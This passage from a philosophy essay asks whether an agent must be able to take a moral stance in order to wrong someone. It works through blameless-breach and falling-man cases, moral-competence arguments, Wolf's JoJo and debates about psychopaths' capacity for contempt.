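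Kant's answer was practical reason, which would cover the Martians. But reasoning might have evolved separately on Earth and on Mars, as vision has evolved several times on Earth, and some reasoners might have no idea of owing anyone anything. Restricting the group to reasoners who do have the idea doesn't help, because the Lombards and the Schlombards both have it. Kant himself could hold that the same law of reason is present in every reasoner in the universe, however badly its development is impeded. Thompson admits that he has only "a mild naturalism" to set against this. He mainly objects to later Kantians, who keep Kant's morality but drop the metaphysics that would make it one law for everybody.

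Thompson leaves the puzzle unsolved. His argument is most persuasive about contracts, which depend on rules that people have made. If the Lombard had stamped on the Schlombard's hand instead of shaking it, we would not need to compare their legal systems to decide that the Schlombard had a complaint. Sharing a thought also doesn't always require a common source. Two mathematicians on different planets who prove that there is no largest prime number have surely proved the same theorem. Thompson could reply that prime numbers would exist even if hardly anyone grasped them, while claims would not. But somebody who thinks that Stalin wronged the minstrels, whatever people typically think, may well hold that claims would exist too.

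Wallace rejects the demand for a prior connection. As Kumar explains, Wallace thinks the demand would leave us unable to say how you wrong a stranger by treading on her gouty toe, unless we counted being fellow humans as a relationship, which he also finds unacceptable. He seems right about the toe. But a theorist who treats the relation as basic can say less about which beings can stand in it. Thompson's puzzle is still useful here, because every answer he considers restricts duties to beings of a kind that can think about what they owe.

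### Breach without fault

Suppose you collect a black suitcase from an airport carousel. It looks just like yours, and you check the tag and find your name, because a practical joker has swapped the tags. You take it home, leaving the owner without her medicine for the evening. When she rings, you will give the suitcase back and apologise, and you may well offer to pay for her taxi. It would be strange to tell her that you have nothing to apologise for because you meant no disrespect.

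Such cases are the best evidence for the claim view. You took her suitcase without her permission, and that seems to be enough to wrong her, even though you weren't careless and showed her no ill will. On Hieronymi's account, an apology withdraws the assertion that people may treat the victim like this, but you made no such assertion.

The literature on self-defence contains similar cases with higher stakes. In a case from *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (McMahan 2005), a man whose car has broken down on a stormy night knocks at a house to ask for a telephone. He doesn't know that his identical twin, a notorious murderer, has escaped from prison and may be nearby. The terrified resident takes him for the murderer and lunges at him with a knife. In a case from *The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing* (Otsuka 2013), you reach out to shake a foreign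 dignitary's hand just as someone projects a realistic hologram of a pistol onto yours. She reasonably believes you are an assassin and draws a gun to shoot you.

Neither the resident nor the dignitary thinks that innocent people's lives don't matter. Still, the innocent twin has done nothing to lose his right not to be stabbed, and most people think he may kill the resident if that is his only way to survive. If the resident killed the twin, it would be natural for the twin's family to say the resident had wronged him, even after they understood the mistake and stopped blaming anyone.

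Judith Jarvis Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, describes the opposite combination. Alfred wants to hasten his dying wife's death and buys what he believes is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks he may give it to her, though he would be gravely at fault, and she concludes that fault has no bearing on whether an act is permissible. I doubt this helps the claim view much. If Alfred's wife later learned the truth, she would surely think he had wronged her by trying to kill her. We could credit her with a claim that nobody try to kill her, but whether Alfred breached that claim would depend on what he intended.

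There are also other ways to explain the apology over the suitcase. Bernard Williams observed that a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel differently about it from any spectator, and that we would think less of him if he didn't. You might apologise from a similar feeling, without admitting that you wronged anyone. *Neglecting Others and Making It Up to Them* argues that we wrong people when we fail to treat their moral status as a source of stringent constraints on what we do, and that requests for compensation mostly concern how to distribute costs fairly. On this account, you didn't neglect the owner's status, but it may still be fairer for you to pay the taxi fare than for her to pay it.

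These explanations are plausible for the regret and the money, but they don't explain as well why the owner seems entitled to an apology. If a fault in the airline's delivery system had sent her suitcase to your house, you would return it and sympathise, but she would have no reason to expect you to apologise. So I think blameless breaches are fairly good evidence that an act can wrong someone without conveying disregard for them.

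These cases are not evidence against the expression requirement, because you, the resident and the dignitary can all take a moral stance. To refute the requirement, a defender of the claim view needs a case in which the wrongdoer lacks this ability.

### Falling people and falling rocks

Thomson comes close to supplying one. You are lying in the sun on your deck. A heavy man is eating his lunch in the park on the cliff above when a villain pushes him over the edge. If he lands on you, he will crush you to death but survive himself. You have just enough time to move your awning, which would deflect him onto the road below and kill him. Thomson thinks you may move it, and that it would make no difference if a gust of wind had blown him off the cliff. Her argument is roughly as follows.

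1. You have a right that the falling man not kill you.
2. If he lands on you, he will kill you and so violate that right.
3. You can prevent this only by killing him.
4. A person who will otherwise violate your right not to be killed, and whom you can stop only by killing, has no right that you not kill him.
5. So you may kill him.

The man is not attacking you, but Thomson does not think killing requires an attack. If a piano and a safe fell off a roof and one of them landed on Alfred, we could sensibly ask which killed him. She also explains why she can't leave rights out and say simply that you may kill whoever will otherwise kill you. Suppose a villain is trying to run you over with a truck, and your only defence is to blow it up with an anti-tank gun. You will kill him unless he shoots you first, but he plainly may not shoot you in self-defence. In her view, the difference is that he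 is about to violate your right, while you are not about to violate his.

McMahan sets out the reply that many of her critics have made.

1. For you to have a right is for other people to be under certain moral constraints. (This is Thomson's own account of rights.)
2. Nothing can be under a moral constraint except in exercising responsible agency, which is why a falling boulder or a charging tiger can't violate a right.
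3. The falling man is not exercising agency, because someone else has hurled his body at you.
4. So he is under no constraint that he would breach by landing on you, and he will not violate your right.

Lang (2017), in *What Follows from Defensive Non-Liability?*, calls this the Stone Objection and traces it to Otsuka (1994), among others. Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (4)* (2003) similarly explains that Otsuka's innocent threats endanger you only as physical objects, without having formed any intention to harm you.

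I think the reply succeeds, because Thomson's support for her first premise is weak. She argues that an innocent but deranged driver who is about to run you over has no right to kill you, and infers that you have a right that he not do so. She relies on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's view that being at liberty to do something means having no duty to refrain from it. The inference works for beings that can have duties. But as Lang notes, a rolling stone has no right to kill you either, because it has no rights to do anything. It doesn't follow that you have a claim against the stone. To apply the inference to the falling man, we would first have to show that he can have a duty about where he lands while he is falling.

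Thomson could reply that the man, unlike the stone, is a moral agent, and that this gives his movements a moral significance the stone's lack. Lang doesn't think this reply is obviously wrong, but expects it to leave the dispute unresolved. The comparison with chess suggests the reply fails, since a grandmaster who faints and knocks over her queen hasn't made a bad move.

Thomson also cites Kamm's observation that if the falling man could steer, he would have to make a greater sacrifice to avoid hitting you than a bystander would have to make to save you. Thomson thinks this is easy to explain if landing on you would violate your right. But a man who can steer is exercising agency, so he can have duties about where he goes. His duty to steer away from you doesn't show that he would have a duty if he could do nothing.

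Her argument is appealing largely because of its conclusion, since most people think that you may shift the awning. Otsuka denies that you may. In his first case, a runaway trolley will run you over unless you destroy it with a grenade, which would also kill an innocent person lying beside the track. He thinks you may not throw the grenade. He next puts the same person inside the trolley, and argues that the change of location can't make a moral difference. Finally, he replaces the trolley with a falling person whose own body is the threat, and concludes that you may not vaporise him either.

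Each step is open to doubt. McMahan, who shares Otsuka's conclusion, noted that some people would throw the grenade even in the first case. Otsuka has since turned to another example, in which you can escape an underground train only by forcing your way into an alcove and crushing the person already there. Jonathan Quong replies that you would be exploiting a space to which this person has a claim, whereas you don't exploit a falling man's body by destroying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* reports that many people find it implausibly restrictive to forbid self-defence against a falling person.

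But you may be entitled to shift the awning even if the man would not be violating your right. Lang argues that theorists have focused too much on what the threatening person has done to lose protection, and that the permission depends more on your having done nothing to make yourself liable to be killed. If an account like his works, we can agree with Thomson that you may shift the awning and with her critics that the man would not be violating your right.

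Even if Thomson were right that the falling man violates your right, he would not be a counterexample to the expression requirement, because he is ordinarily able to take a moral stance. But if violating a right takes no agency, it is hard to see why it should take the potential to exercise agency later. A falling baby would then violate your right too, and that would be a counterexample. I find it very hard to believe that the baby violates your right, which is another reason to think Thomson is wrong.

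### What it takes to owe a duty

If the falling man violates no right, an agent must at least control what it is doing to breach a claim. That condition excludes rocks and people thrown off cliffs, but not the tiger, which moves under its own power and still owes you nothing. So the claim view must also explain which agents can have duties, and some of its defenders require more than others. Otsuka counts his dignitary as responsible because she is sane, controls what she does and knows its likely consequences. According to Kumar, Wallace holds that only beings who can think of themselves as capable of wronging and being wronged can wrong others. Darwall requires that an agent be able to hold himself to other people's demands.

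On Wallace's or Darwall's standard, the expression requirement seems to hold after all. Someone who can treat your claim as binding can also refuse to, and by refusing he takes a stance on how he may treat you. So anyone who can owe you a duty can make moral statements through his actions. But this gives the requirement a different basis from Hieronymi's. Beings without this ability could not wrong you because they would have no duties to breach, and what a particular breach conveyed could still be irrelevant to whether it wronged you.

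Wallace may be closer to Hieronymi than this suggests. As Kumar presents his view, you are wronged because your claim did not play its proper part in the agent's deliberation, not because of what happens to you as a result. That describes contempt and indifference well, but it has trouble explaining the suitcase case. You checked the tag because you gave other people's claims to their luggage the weight they deserved, and you still took her suitcase. Wallace could say that you didn't wrong her, but then he would lose the claim view's best evidence. Otherwise, he has to allow that a claim can fail to guide you simply because you are mistaken about the facts.

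Thompson's account leaves more room for the two views to disagree. He requires only that beings of the relevant kind typically come to grasp what they owe one another, and allows individual exceptions. How confused someone can be and still count depends on the system of duties, as do the wrongs we can properly attribute to him. So a man might owe you duties because he is human, and deliberately breach them, even though he has never been able to see anyone as having a claim on him. He would wrong you on the claim view. Whether he could wrong you under the expression requirement depends on how much he must understand to take a stance towards you.

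## What a wrongdoer must understand, and whether it must agree

To "expect" something of someone can mean to predict that he will do it or to hold him to doing it. If your brother has been late for family dinners for ten years, you predict that he will be late tonight, but you still hold him to being on time. A demand that you hold someone to is a normative expectation, and you can maintain it even when you are sure he will fail to meet it. In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), Wallace connects these expectations with reactive attitudes such as resentment and indignation. On his account, to hold someone to a demand is to be prone to these attitudes if he breaches it, or at least to think they would be appropriate.

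People don't seriously hold gulls or photocopiers to moral standards, even if they shout at them. Philosophers usually say that such things lack moral competence, which *Psychopaths and Symmetry* (Talbert 2021) defines as the ability to recognise moral considerations and respond to them. That definition covers several abilities, and an agent can have some of them without the others.

### Four abilities

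Suppose a photographer visits a village with a rule against photographing mourners. He may know the rule. He may also understand that it exists because grieving people don't want strangers to keep a record of their grief. He may be able to follow it by leaving his camera in his bag. And he may endorse it, meaning he thinks it is a good rule and holds himself to it.

Knowing a moral rule, understanding the reason for it, being able to follow it and agreeing with it are different things. A four-year-old knows that she mustn't hit her brother long before she can see why. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker, survived an explosion that drove an iron bar through his skull. *Responsibility, Incompetence, and Psychopathy* (Brink, 2013) reports that he afterwards had great difficulty doing what he himself judged he ought to do. He could presumably understand and endorse a rule that he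 struggled to follow. A war photographer may understand exactly why mourners object to being photographed, and be able to stop, but believe that the public's need to know matters more.

Being able to follow a rule can mean being able to do what it requires, or being able to do so for the reason behind it. A photographer who sees nothing wrong with taking the pictures may still leave his camera in his bag because he has heard that the villagers smash cameras. He can do the first, but perhaps not the second.

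Brink requires a responsible agent to be able to recognise wrongdoing and to conform to that recognition. Wallace similarly requires the ability to grasp moral reasons and to regulate one's behaviour by them. Levy requires more understanding. He argues that to flout a requirement, you must know that it exists and either grasp its rationale or have some other reason to think it worthy of respect. He criticises Watson for holding people responsible for cruelty as long as they have the concept of cruelty. Suppose scientists discover that plants suffer when we cut them. Picking roses may then turn out to have been cruel all along, but Levy thinks we would not be responsible for that cruelty, because we had the concept but didn't know that it applied.

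None of these authors requires the agent to endorse the norm. Macnamara comes closest in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency* by requiring a capacity for guilt, because it is hard to feel guilty about breaking a rule you consider worthless. At the other extreme, Scanlon, Smith and Talbert think we can blame anyone who weighs reasons in general, even if he cannot recognise moral ones. Kelly agrees with them about who can act wrongly but not about whom we may blame.

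### Whether the wrongdoer can understand the complaint

There are three main arguments for requiring moral competence. Watson gave the best-known version of one of them, the intelligibility argument, in *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987).

1. Resentment is an incipient form of communication, which addresses a moral demand to the wrongdoer.
2. It makes sense to address a demand to someone only if he can understand it.
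3. So it makes sense to resent someone only if he can understand moral demands.

Macnamara explains what understanding involves. If she tells her children to clean their rooms and their grandmother does it instead, the demand has not achieved its aim, because it was addressed to the children. Blame is likewise addressed to the wrongdoer, and its aim is for him to feel guilt, which he would naturally express by apologising and making amends. Someone who cannot respond in this way cannot be the addressee of blame, just as someone who cannot make a promise cannot be a groom. Guilt takes moral competence because it involves appreciating that you did wrong.

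Scanlon objects that we often keep resentment to ourselves, and a private emotion communicates nothing. Macnamara replies by distinguishing a message from the act of sending it. A "No Trespassing" sign lying in a garage is already a message. She thinks resentment is a message because it represents someone as having done wrong and has the function of getting him to see this too. By a function she means an effect that helps explain why something still exists, as pumping blood helps explain why there are hearts. Resentment has often led people to feel guilty and repair the damage, which keeps moral communities together. People who grow up in these communities learn to care about the things whose violation they resent. She admits that psychologists have yet to test whether resentful faces make people feel guilty.

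Another objection is that blame can be a protest, which need not seek anything from the wrongdoer. People can protest to affirm their own standing, as Talbert has argued, or to keep a community from forgetting a wrong, as Smith says of blaming slaveholders who died long ago. Macnamara answers that a thing can keep its function while being used for something else, as a stapler still has the function of fastening paper when it is used to hold a door open. That may be true, but using a stapler this way isn't a mistake. Likewise, if resentment can also serve as a protest, its usual function doesn't show that we make a mistake when we resent someone who will never understand.

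Even if the argument succeeds, it limits only whom it makes sense to blame. Suppose you write an angry letter to a neighbour who cut down your apple tree, then learn that he cannot read. The letter was pointless, but he still cut down your tree. Macnamara warns that blame can misfire for many reasons, so we cannot infer from the misfire alone that its target is not a responsible agent. It would be even rasher to infer that the target did nothing wrong.

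### Whether the demand is fair

Wallace's main argument is about fairness.

1. To hold someone to a moral demand is to be ready to blame him if he breaches it, and blame is a burden.
2. It is unfair to expose someone to this burden if he cannot grasp the reasons behind the demand and act on them.
3. So it is unfair to hold someone to moral demands if he lacks these abilities.

Brink has a similar view, on which responsibility requires a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. Besides competence, this includes freedom from undue interference, which a man with a gun to his head lacks. Brink summarises the relation between wrongdoing and blame in a formula:

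D = W × R

On this account, how much blame or punishment someone deserves depends on how serious the wrong was and how responsible he was for it. If he was not responsible at all, he deserves none, but the wrong is just as serious. Showing that it would be unfair to blame him therefore does not settle how badly he behaved.

Wallace goes further, concluding that people who lack the general ability to grasp and act on the reasons behind moral obligations are exempt from the obligations as well as from blame. His reason, in a passage that Kelly quotes, is that it "does not seem fair to demand" compliance from them. If he is right, they have no duties to breach, and the fairness argument would imply that they cannot wrong anyone.

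That inference is doubtful, because it can be unfair to demand what someone owes you. A landlord who insists on the rent the day after his tenant's child has died behaves badly, but the tenant still owes the rent. Wallace also says an exemption shows that someone who is not a morally accountable agent has done "an impermissible act". He may mean only that the act would have been impermissible for an accountable agent. But if the act really was impermissible, the exemption does not remove the wrong.

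### Whether the act shows disrespect

The disrespect argument concerns the act, not how we may respond to it. A goat that eats the flowers on a grave fails to show respect for the dead, but it doesn't disrespect them as a vandal would by trampling the same flowers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levy and Shoemaker both hold that disrespect, unlike a mere failure of respect, requires the ability to understand the norms one violates. They use this claim to limit blame, so an argument about wronging needs a further premise.

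1. An agent wrongs someone only if it shows her disrespect.
2. To show her disrespect, it must flout her claim to better treatment.
3. An agent can flout a claim only if it can grasp that claim.
4. So an agent that cannot grasp moral claims cannot wrong anyone.

Levy defends the third premise partly by citing dictionary definitions of "flout" and "ignore". To ignore something, in the modern sense, is to refuse to take notice of it, which you cannot do if you don't know it is there. He writes that someone who cannot grasp the demand for justification challenges his victim's standing only in the sense in which a tsunami does. He is right about these words, but his opponents could say instead that a man "disregards" your claim when he knowingly hurts you and gives your pain no weight, even if he has never understood that you have a claim.

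The argument also needs the premise that wronging someone requires disrespecting them, which is less plausible. The traveller who took the wrong suitcase after checking the tag seems to have wronged its owner without disrespecting her. A defender could say instead that only agents *able* to show disrespect can wrong anyone, which is consistent with the traveller's case. But that is nearly the expression requirement itself, so the argument would assume most of what it was supposed to prove. We could still use the argument to work out how much understanding an agent needs to meet the requirement, if we already had some other reason to accept the requirement.

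### JoJo

The example philosophers most often use to test these arguments comes from Wolf's *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987). JoJo is the favourite son of Jo the First, a sadistic dictator. As a boy he spends his days with his father, and he grows up to share his father's values. As ruler, he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and on reflection he wholeheartedly wants to be this sort of person.

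JoJo acts on his own values, but Wolf doubts that he is responsible, because nobody with his childhood could have been expected to turn out differently. She concludes that responsible agents must also be sane, by which she means that they can know right from wrong and appreciate the world for what it is. She thinks many slaveholders and Nazis were not fully responsible, for the same reason.

In *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) tested whether other people share Susan Wolf's intuition about JoJo. They wrote three versions of his story and gave each to thirty students, who rated how blameworthy he was from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

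| Version | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A dictator whose upbringing the story does not mention | 5.8 |
| JoJo, who grows up under his father in a country cut off from the world | 4.77 |
| The same JoJo, who spends a year abroad and sees leaders treat people well | 4.93 |

The students blamed JoJo less when they knew about his childhood, and the difference between the first two averages was statistically significant. But they still blamed him a good deal, and nobody who read the second version thought he was blameless. The year abroad made no significant difference. This surprised Faraci and Shoemaker, who had expected people to excuse JoJo mainly because he hadn't met any alternative. They suggest that the students may have thought his ignorance was too deep for a year abroad to cure, but still partly his own fault. They also object that Wolf moves too quickly from the claim that JoJo doesn't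 know his conduct is wrong to the claim that he can't know it.

The fairness argument gives JoJo his best defence, since he had so little chance to learn better. It is less clear how the intelligibility argument applies to him. He knows what a demand is, because he constantly makes them, and after his year abroad he knows that other people reject what he does. But he may be unable to see why a prisoner's suffering should count against his whims, in which case he would understand the prisoner's protest without recognising it as a reason to stop.

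On the disrespect argument, JoJo cannot flout his prisoners' claims if he is unable to grasp that they have any. But it is hard to deny that he takes a moral stance towards them. Faraci and Shoemaker describe him as intending ill will towards his subjects and believing that he is right to do so. He thinks he may treat them however he likes. This view is false, and perhaps he could never have discovered that, but he still makes a moral statement by acting on it. So he can satisfy the expression requirement, which requires only the ability to form moral views, while failing Wolf's test of sanity, which requires the ability to form correct ones.

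### From "we cannot blame him" to "he did not wrong her"

The survey asked only about blame. Suppose that one of JoJo's prisoners survives, learns how he grew up, and decides it would be unfair to blame him. It would be extraordinary if she also decided that he hadn't wronged her. She might direct part of her complaint at his father, as we might complain to the owner of a dangerous dog. But if accidents rather than any person had given JoJo his values, she would still have a complaint about what he did to her.

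Kelly thinks it morally suspect to tell a victim that nobody wronged her because the person who mistreated her could not have done better. In her view, what someone ought to have done depends on what a morally motivated person would have done, and we need a standard of this kind to properly acknowledge what wrongdoing does to its victims. She compares it to tort law, under which someone who heroically saves a life may still have to compensate the owner of property she damaged in the rescue. The compensation depends on what happened to the owner, and we can still admire the rescuer.

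The comparison has limits, since making the rescuer pay may just be a sensible way to share the cost. A more serious objection is that nobody can have a duty they are unable to fulfil. But JoJo has a duty not to torture people, and he is able to leave them alone, as he would if torture began to bore him. He may be unable to let respect for them be his reason for refraining, but it is far from obvious that his prisoners' claim against torture includes a claim that he refrain for that reason.

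So "he did not wrong her" does not follow from "we cannot blame him" without a further premise about what it takes to owe someone a duty. Kelly also relies on such a premise, though a less demanding one. She sets aside people who cannot respond to reasons of any sort, even selfish ones, because they are unfit for any kind of practical direction. If only the harm to victims mattered, it would be hard to see why she should exclude these people, since a blow from someone in a delirium hurts just as much. Her limit depends on the idea that moral standards are for agents who can act on reasons. Someone who accepts that idea could reasonably ask why the ability to act on selfish reasons is enough to make those standards apply.

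### Whether the wrongdoer must agree

A landlord might keep a departing tenant's deposit even though he knows that he promised to return it, understands why she is relying on the promise and has the money to pay. He thinks that morality is a superstition and that promises bind only the gullible. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist. If you could wrong people only by breaching norms that you endorse, this landlord would not wrong his tenant, and no convinced amoralist could wrong anyone. A landlord who was less sure of amoralism could make himself incapable of wronging anyone by reading books that convinced him of it.

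A landlord who knows what his tenant is entitled to and dismisses it seems more contemptuous than one who endorses the norm but gives in to temptation. He is also the clearest case of someone flouting a claim. The disrespect argument therefore counts against requiring a wrongdoer to endorse the norm, since on that argument he needs to understand a claim in order to reject it.

Some philosophers think that people have a reason to act only if it connects with something they already care about. On that view, a landlord who doesn't care about keeping promises may have no reason to return a tenant's deposit. But the tenant is asking only for her money, and she can be entitled to it whatever he cares about.

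A weaker proposal, of which Darwall's condition on who can owe a duty is an example, is that a wrongdoer must be *able* to endorse the norm. Whether this is plausible depends on what "able" means. If it means that the landlord could come to endorse the norm with his present character, then the more thoroughly he hardened himself, the weaker the case that he wrongs anyone. On this reading, a bigot whom no argument or experience could move could not wrong the people he hates.

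"Able" could instead mean that he has the general abilities people use to come to accept norms, such as considering a reason, comparing it with other reasons and changing his mind. The landlord and the bigot both have these abilities. This reading is more plausible, but it adds little to the requirement that an agent be able to see the reason behind a norm.

Requiring a wrongdoer to accept a norm, as well as understand it, adds something if it is possible to see the reason behind a norm without feeling its force. An anthropologist may be able to explain a taboo better than anyone who follows it, and predict what will offend people, without feeling that the taboo has any force. Similarly, it is an open question whether an AI system that can explain and follow a norm could ever accept it. If seeing the reason behind a norm means feeling at least some of its force, then understanding already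 includes a little endorsement, and the anthropologist doesn't fully understand the taboo. But she could still insult her hosts by deliberately breaking it, because she knows what that would mean to them. So it seems that an outsider's understanding can be enough for disrespect.

### An ability that the wrongdoer does not use

Talbert raises a problem for the view that disrespect requires moral competence. Suppose two people each injure you because it helps them get what they want. Both know that they will hurt you, and neither considers whether this is justified. One could have recognised that it was wrong, while the other is a psychopath who could not. They had the same thoughts, so if only one of them showed you contempt, the difference must come from an ability that the competent one had but did not use.

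Dana Nelkin holds that psychopaths cannot show real contempt because they lack moral understanding. On her account, cruel indifference means being aware of a moral consideration and not caring about it. Talbert replies that an attacker who could understand the consideration, but doesn't use that ability, is also unaware of it. He thinks the attacker would have to actually understand the consideration, not just be able to, in order to be indifferent in Nelkin's sense.

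So a defender of the competence condition faces a dilemma. If she requires only the ability to understand, it is unclear what that ability adds to an act in which the agent doesn't use it. If she requires actual understanding, then only people who know that they are doing wrong can show disrespect, which excludes the many ordinary wrongdoers who never considered whether their act was wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a wider debate about whether blame requires actual awareness or only a capacity for it. Gideon Rosen, whom Talbert discusses, thinks people are to blame only if they knowingly did wrong, either on this occasion or on an earlier one that led to their present ignorance. Since we can rarely be confident that they did, he concludes that we can rarely be confident that anyone is to blame.

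Brink gives a good reason to reject actual understanding as a condition of responsibility. If we excused everyone who failed to use their moral abilities properly, we would excuse every wrongdoer, because every wrongdoer has failed to recognise a reason or to act on it. He therefore requires only that an agent regularly recognise sufficient reasons and act on them. If she had to do so always, only agents who never do wrong would count as responsible. Nor is it enough that she would do so in at least one possible situation. A woman with agoraphobia might be able to leave her house only if someone threatened to kill her, and we would not blame her for failing to go out to prevent a petty theft.

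This explains why having the ability matters to blame, but Talbert asked what the ability adds to the contempt in an act. The best reply is that it affects what we can learn from someone's failure to notice. Suppose a manager presents a junior colleague's idea as his own without thinking. He would never have done this with the director's idea, because he would have noticed at once whose it was. Since he regularly notices such things, his failure to notice here shows how little the junior colleague matters to him. If he were unable to recognise that ideas belong to anyone, his failure would show nothing about his attitude to the junior colleague in particular.

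This reply works for the manager, but not for someone who is equally thoughtless towards everybody, because his failure to notice his victim's claim doesn't single her out. The reply also doesn't show that an incompetent agent conveys nothing. Both of the people who injured you knew that they would hurt you and went ahead, which may be enough to convey how little you count. Kelly also doubts that we can reliably tell an unused ability from a missing one. The manager's behaviour towards the director is evidence that he has the ability, but he may have a blind spot that leaves him unable to see junior staff as authors of anything.

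Defenders of the expression requirement can also accept that an unused ability adds no contempt. They could argue that, as with the blunder at chess, an agent without the ability can't wrong anyone, because it owes nobody anything. This would avoid the dilemma, but they would have to give up the disrespect argument. Competence would then matter because owing a duty requires it, and Kelly would reply that JoJo owed his prisoners a duty whether or not he could ever have understood it.

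## Psychopaths and rational aliens

Unlike JoJo, who has terrible moral views, the psychopath in philosophers' examples has none. He is good at getting what he wants, and he knows when he is hurting people, but he cannot see their pain as a reason to stop. Ordinary wrongdoers can all take a moral stance, so we cannot learn from them whether wronging someone requires that ability. We might learn this from the psychopath, because he controls what he does and may lack the ability altogether.

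In *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, Wonderly retells a real case from the work of the psychologist Robert Hare. A man on his way to a party stopped to buy beer and realised he had left his wallet at home. He didn't want to walk back, so he picked up a heavy piece of wood and robbed the nearest petrol station, seriously injuring the attendant. Most people would say that he wronged the attendant. But if he was as unable as a bear to see a reason to spare the attendant, it is not obvious why we should say that he wronged the attendant but a bear would not have.

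### The idealised psychopath

The clinical picture of psychopathy goes back to *The Mask of Sanity*, published by the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley in 1941. According to Ramirez, in *Psychopathy, Moral Reasons, and Responsibility*, most of Cleckley's patients lied, cheated and manipulated people but were not murderers. Cleckley compared one of them, Frank, to someone who is colour-blind. Frank could talk about good and evil and say that he understood, but the words did not move him, and he could not realise what he was missing. Hare later developed a checklist of twenty items, such as callousness and impulsivity, each worth up to two points. Most people score about five, and the threshold for diagnosis is 25 to 30, depending on the country.

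Philosophers use a simpler figure, a psychopath who is generally rational but does not understand that other people's interests can give him reasons apart from what he stands to gain. When he is hitting the attendant, he can see that the screams are a reason to hurry, because they might bring the police, but not that they are a reason to stop.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone could be like this. Wonderly reports that Jeanette Kennett and Steve Matthews call the robbery stupid as well as immoral, and suspect that psychopaths manage their own lives badly for the same reasons they treat others badly. Paul Litton argues that anyone who can govern himself rationally can also grasp moral considerations. If he is right, the idealised psychopath is impossible. Still, it seems easy enough to imagine a man who plans carefully for his own enjoyment and gives no weight to anything else.

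### Three verdicts

Talbert places the main positions on a scale, according to how much each attributes to the psychopath.

| | Is he cruel? | May we hold him accountable? |
|---|---|---|
| Talbert, Scanlon and Angela Smith | Yes | Yes |
| Gary Watson (2011) | Yes | No |
| Dana Nelkin (2015) | No | No |

These verdicts are about blame, but they bear on who can wrong others. Cruelty is presumably a stance towards its victim, so if Talbert or Watson is right, the psychopath seems to meet the expression requirement. If Nelkin is right, the psychopath probably doesn't meet it, and anyone who accepts the requirement would have to say that the robber did not wrong the attendant. Nelkin does not have to say this, since someone can wrong others without being to blame.

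In *The Significance of Choice*, his 1986 Oxford lectures, Scanlon explains why a lack of moral concern need not excuse anyone. He thinks that moral criticism applies to people who can reflect on their reasons and govern their conduct accordingly. Very young children and people acting in their sleep lack this general ability, so we do not blame them. But when someone has the ability and lacks only concern for the welfare of others, that lack seems to Scanlon more like a moral fault than an excuse.

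However, not caring about others differs from being unable to see why one should. Scanlon also describes moral judgement as applying to possible partners in a search for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A man who can't see why anyone else's pain matters could hardly be a partner in that search. So the lectures give some support to both sides, although Scanlon later said explicitly that someone who is blind to moral reasons can still be open to moral criticism.

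Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that being morally responsible for something always means being answerable for it. When we blame someone, we implicitly ask her to justify herself, which makes sense for anything that reflects her judgements about reasons, but not for something like her height.

Smith is replying to an article with the same main title, Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), which treats these as three kinds of responsibility. In one of Shoemaker's examples, George gives his wife Martha carnations every anniversary, though she has hinted for years that she wants something else. She is merely disappointed in him. In another, she swings a golf club at him after discovering that he has had several affairs. Shoemaker thinks George is answerable for the carnations but accountable for the affairs. Smith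 thinks he is answerable for both, and that the affairs are simply a much more serious failing.

If Smith is right, there is no separate kind of responsibility that a psychopath could escape when his acts reflect his judgements. The robber can answer for what he did in at least one sense, since he can tell us that he hit the attendant because he wanted beer. But the attendant wants to know what gave him the right, and the robber may not understand that question.

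This is roughly why Watson thinks the psychopath is cruel but not accountable. The cruelty is his own, but he is incapable of the mutual recognition that moral demands presuppose. When we demand that he stop, he can treat the demand only as pressure, and give in or not as it suits him.

### "Your pain is no reason"

Talbert's argument that psychopaths can show contempt, which he first gave in 2008, runs roughly as follows.

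1. A psychopath can judge that something is a reason to act. For example, he can judge that wanting a beer is a reason to rob a shop.
2. So he can also judge that something is not a reason, such as the pain he will cause.
3. When he knowingly hurts someone to get what he wants, he acts on the judgement that her pain is no reason to refrain.
4. Acting on that judgement conveys contempt for her.

Talbert accepts that a psychopath cannot make the corresponding judgement about his victim's moral standing, because he has no grasp of moral standing.

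Watson invented a creature called Psychlops to test this kind of argument. Psychlops can judge that a flavour counts in favour of eating something, and that it has reason to do whatever will get it tasty food. It cannot take anything else into account. If Psychlops eats you, its behaviour implies that your death does not matter. Yet Watson thinks it is "too simple a creature to be malicious, as distinct from ferocious". If so, the fourth step does not hold for every creature that makes judgements about reasons.

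Watson allows that psychopaths can be malicious. They live among us as colleagues, competitors and relatives, and some enjoy causing pain. They can also oppose what other people want simply because those people want it. For example, a psychopath who knows that a colleague hopes for a transfer to be near her family might block it just to see her disappointed. Psychlops could not do this, because it takes no interest in what anyone hopes for.

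Nelkin replies that a lack of respect differs considerably from disrespect, and that greater sophistication does not turn one into the other. However clever a psychopath is, he still cannot see other people's interests as giving him reasons, so she doubts that he can show any more ill will than Psychlops can.

That seems more plausible for the robber than for the man who blocks his colleague's transfer. The robber wanted beer, and the attendant was in his way. The other man wants his colleague to be miserable, and he doesn't need any moral concepts to want that. This seems to be a clear case of ill will. The expression requirement concerns an ability, so a psychopath who is capable of spite might meet it even when he acts from mere indifference, as the robber did.

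But someone can want a person to be miserable without thinking it's permissible to make her miserable. So the spiteful colleague can make a moral statement only if the term means something weaker than Hieronymi had in mind, such as a refusal to give someone's interests any weight.

### Kindness and cruelty

Nelkin next argues from the case of a psychopath who enjoys watching other people have fun, much as he enjoys beer, cigarettes and car chases. He may enjoy their fun even more when he causes it. But he doesn't see their interests as reasons and does nothing for their sake, so Nelkin thinks he isn't kind. She infers by symmetry that a psychopath who enjoys causing pain isn't cruel just because he enjoys it. To be cruel, he would also have to judge, for example, that his victim's moral standing is not a good enough reason to stop.

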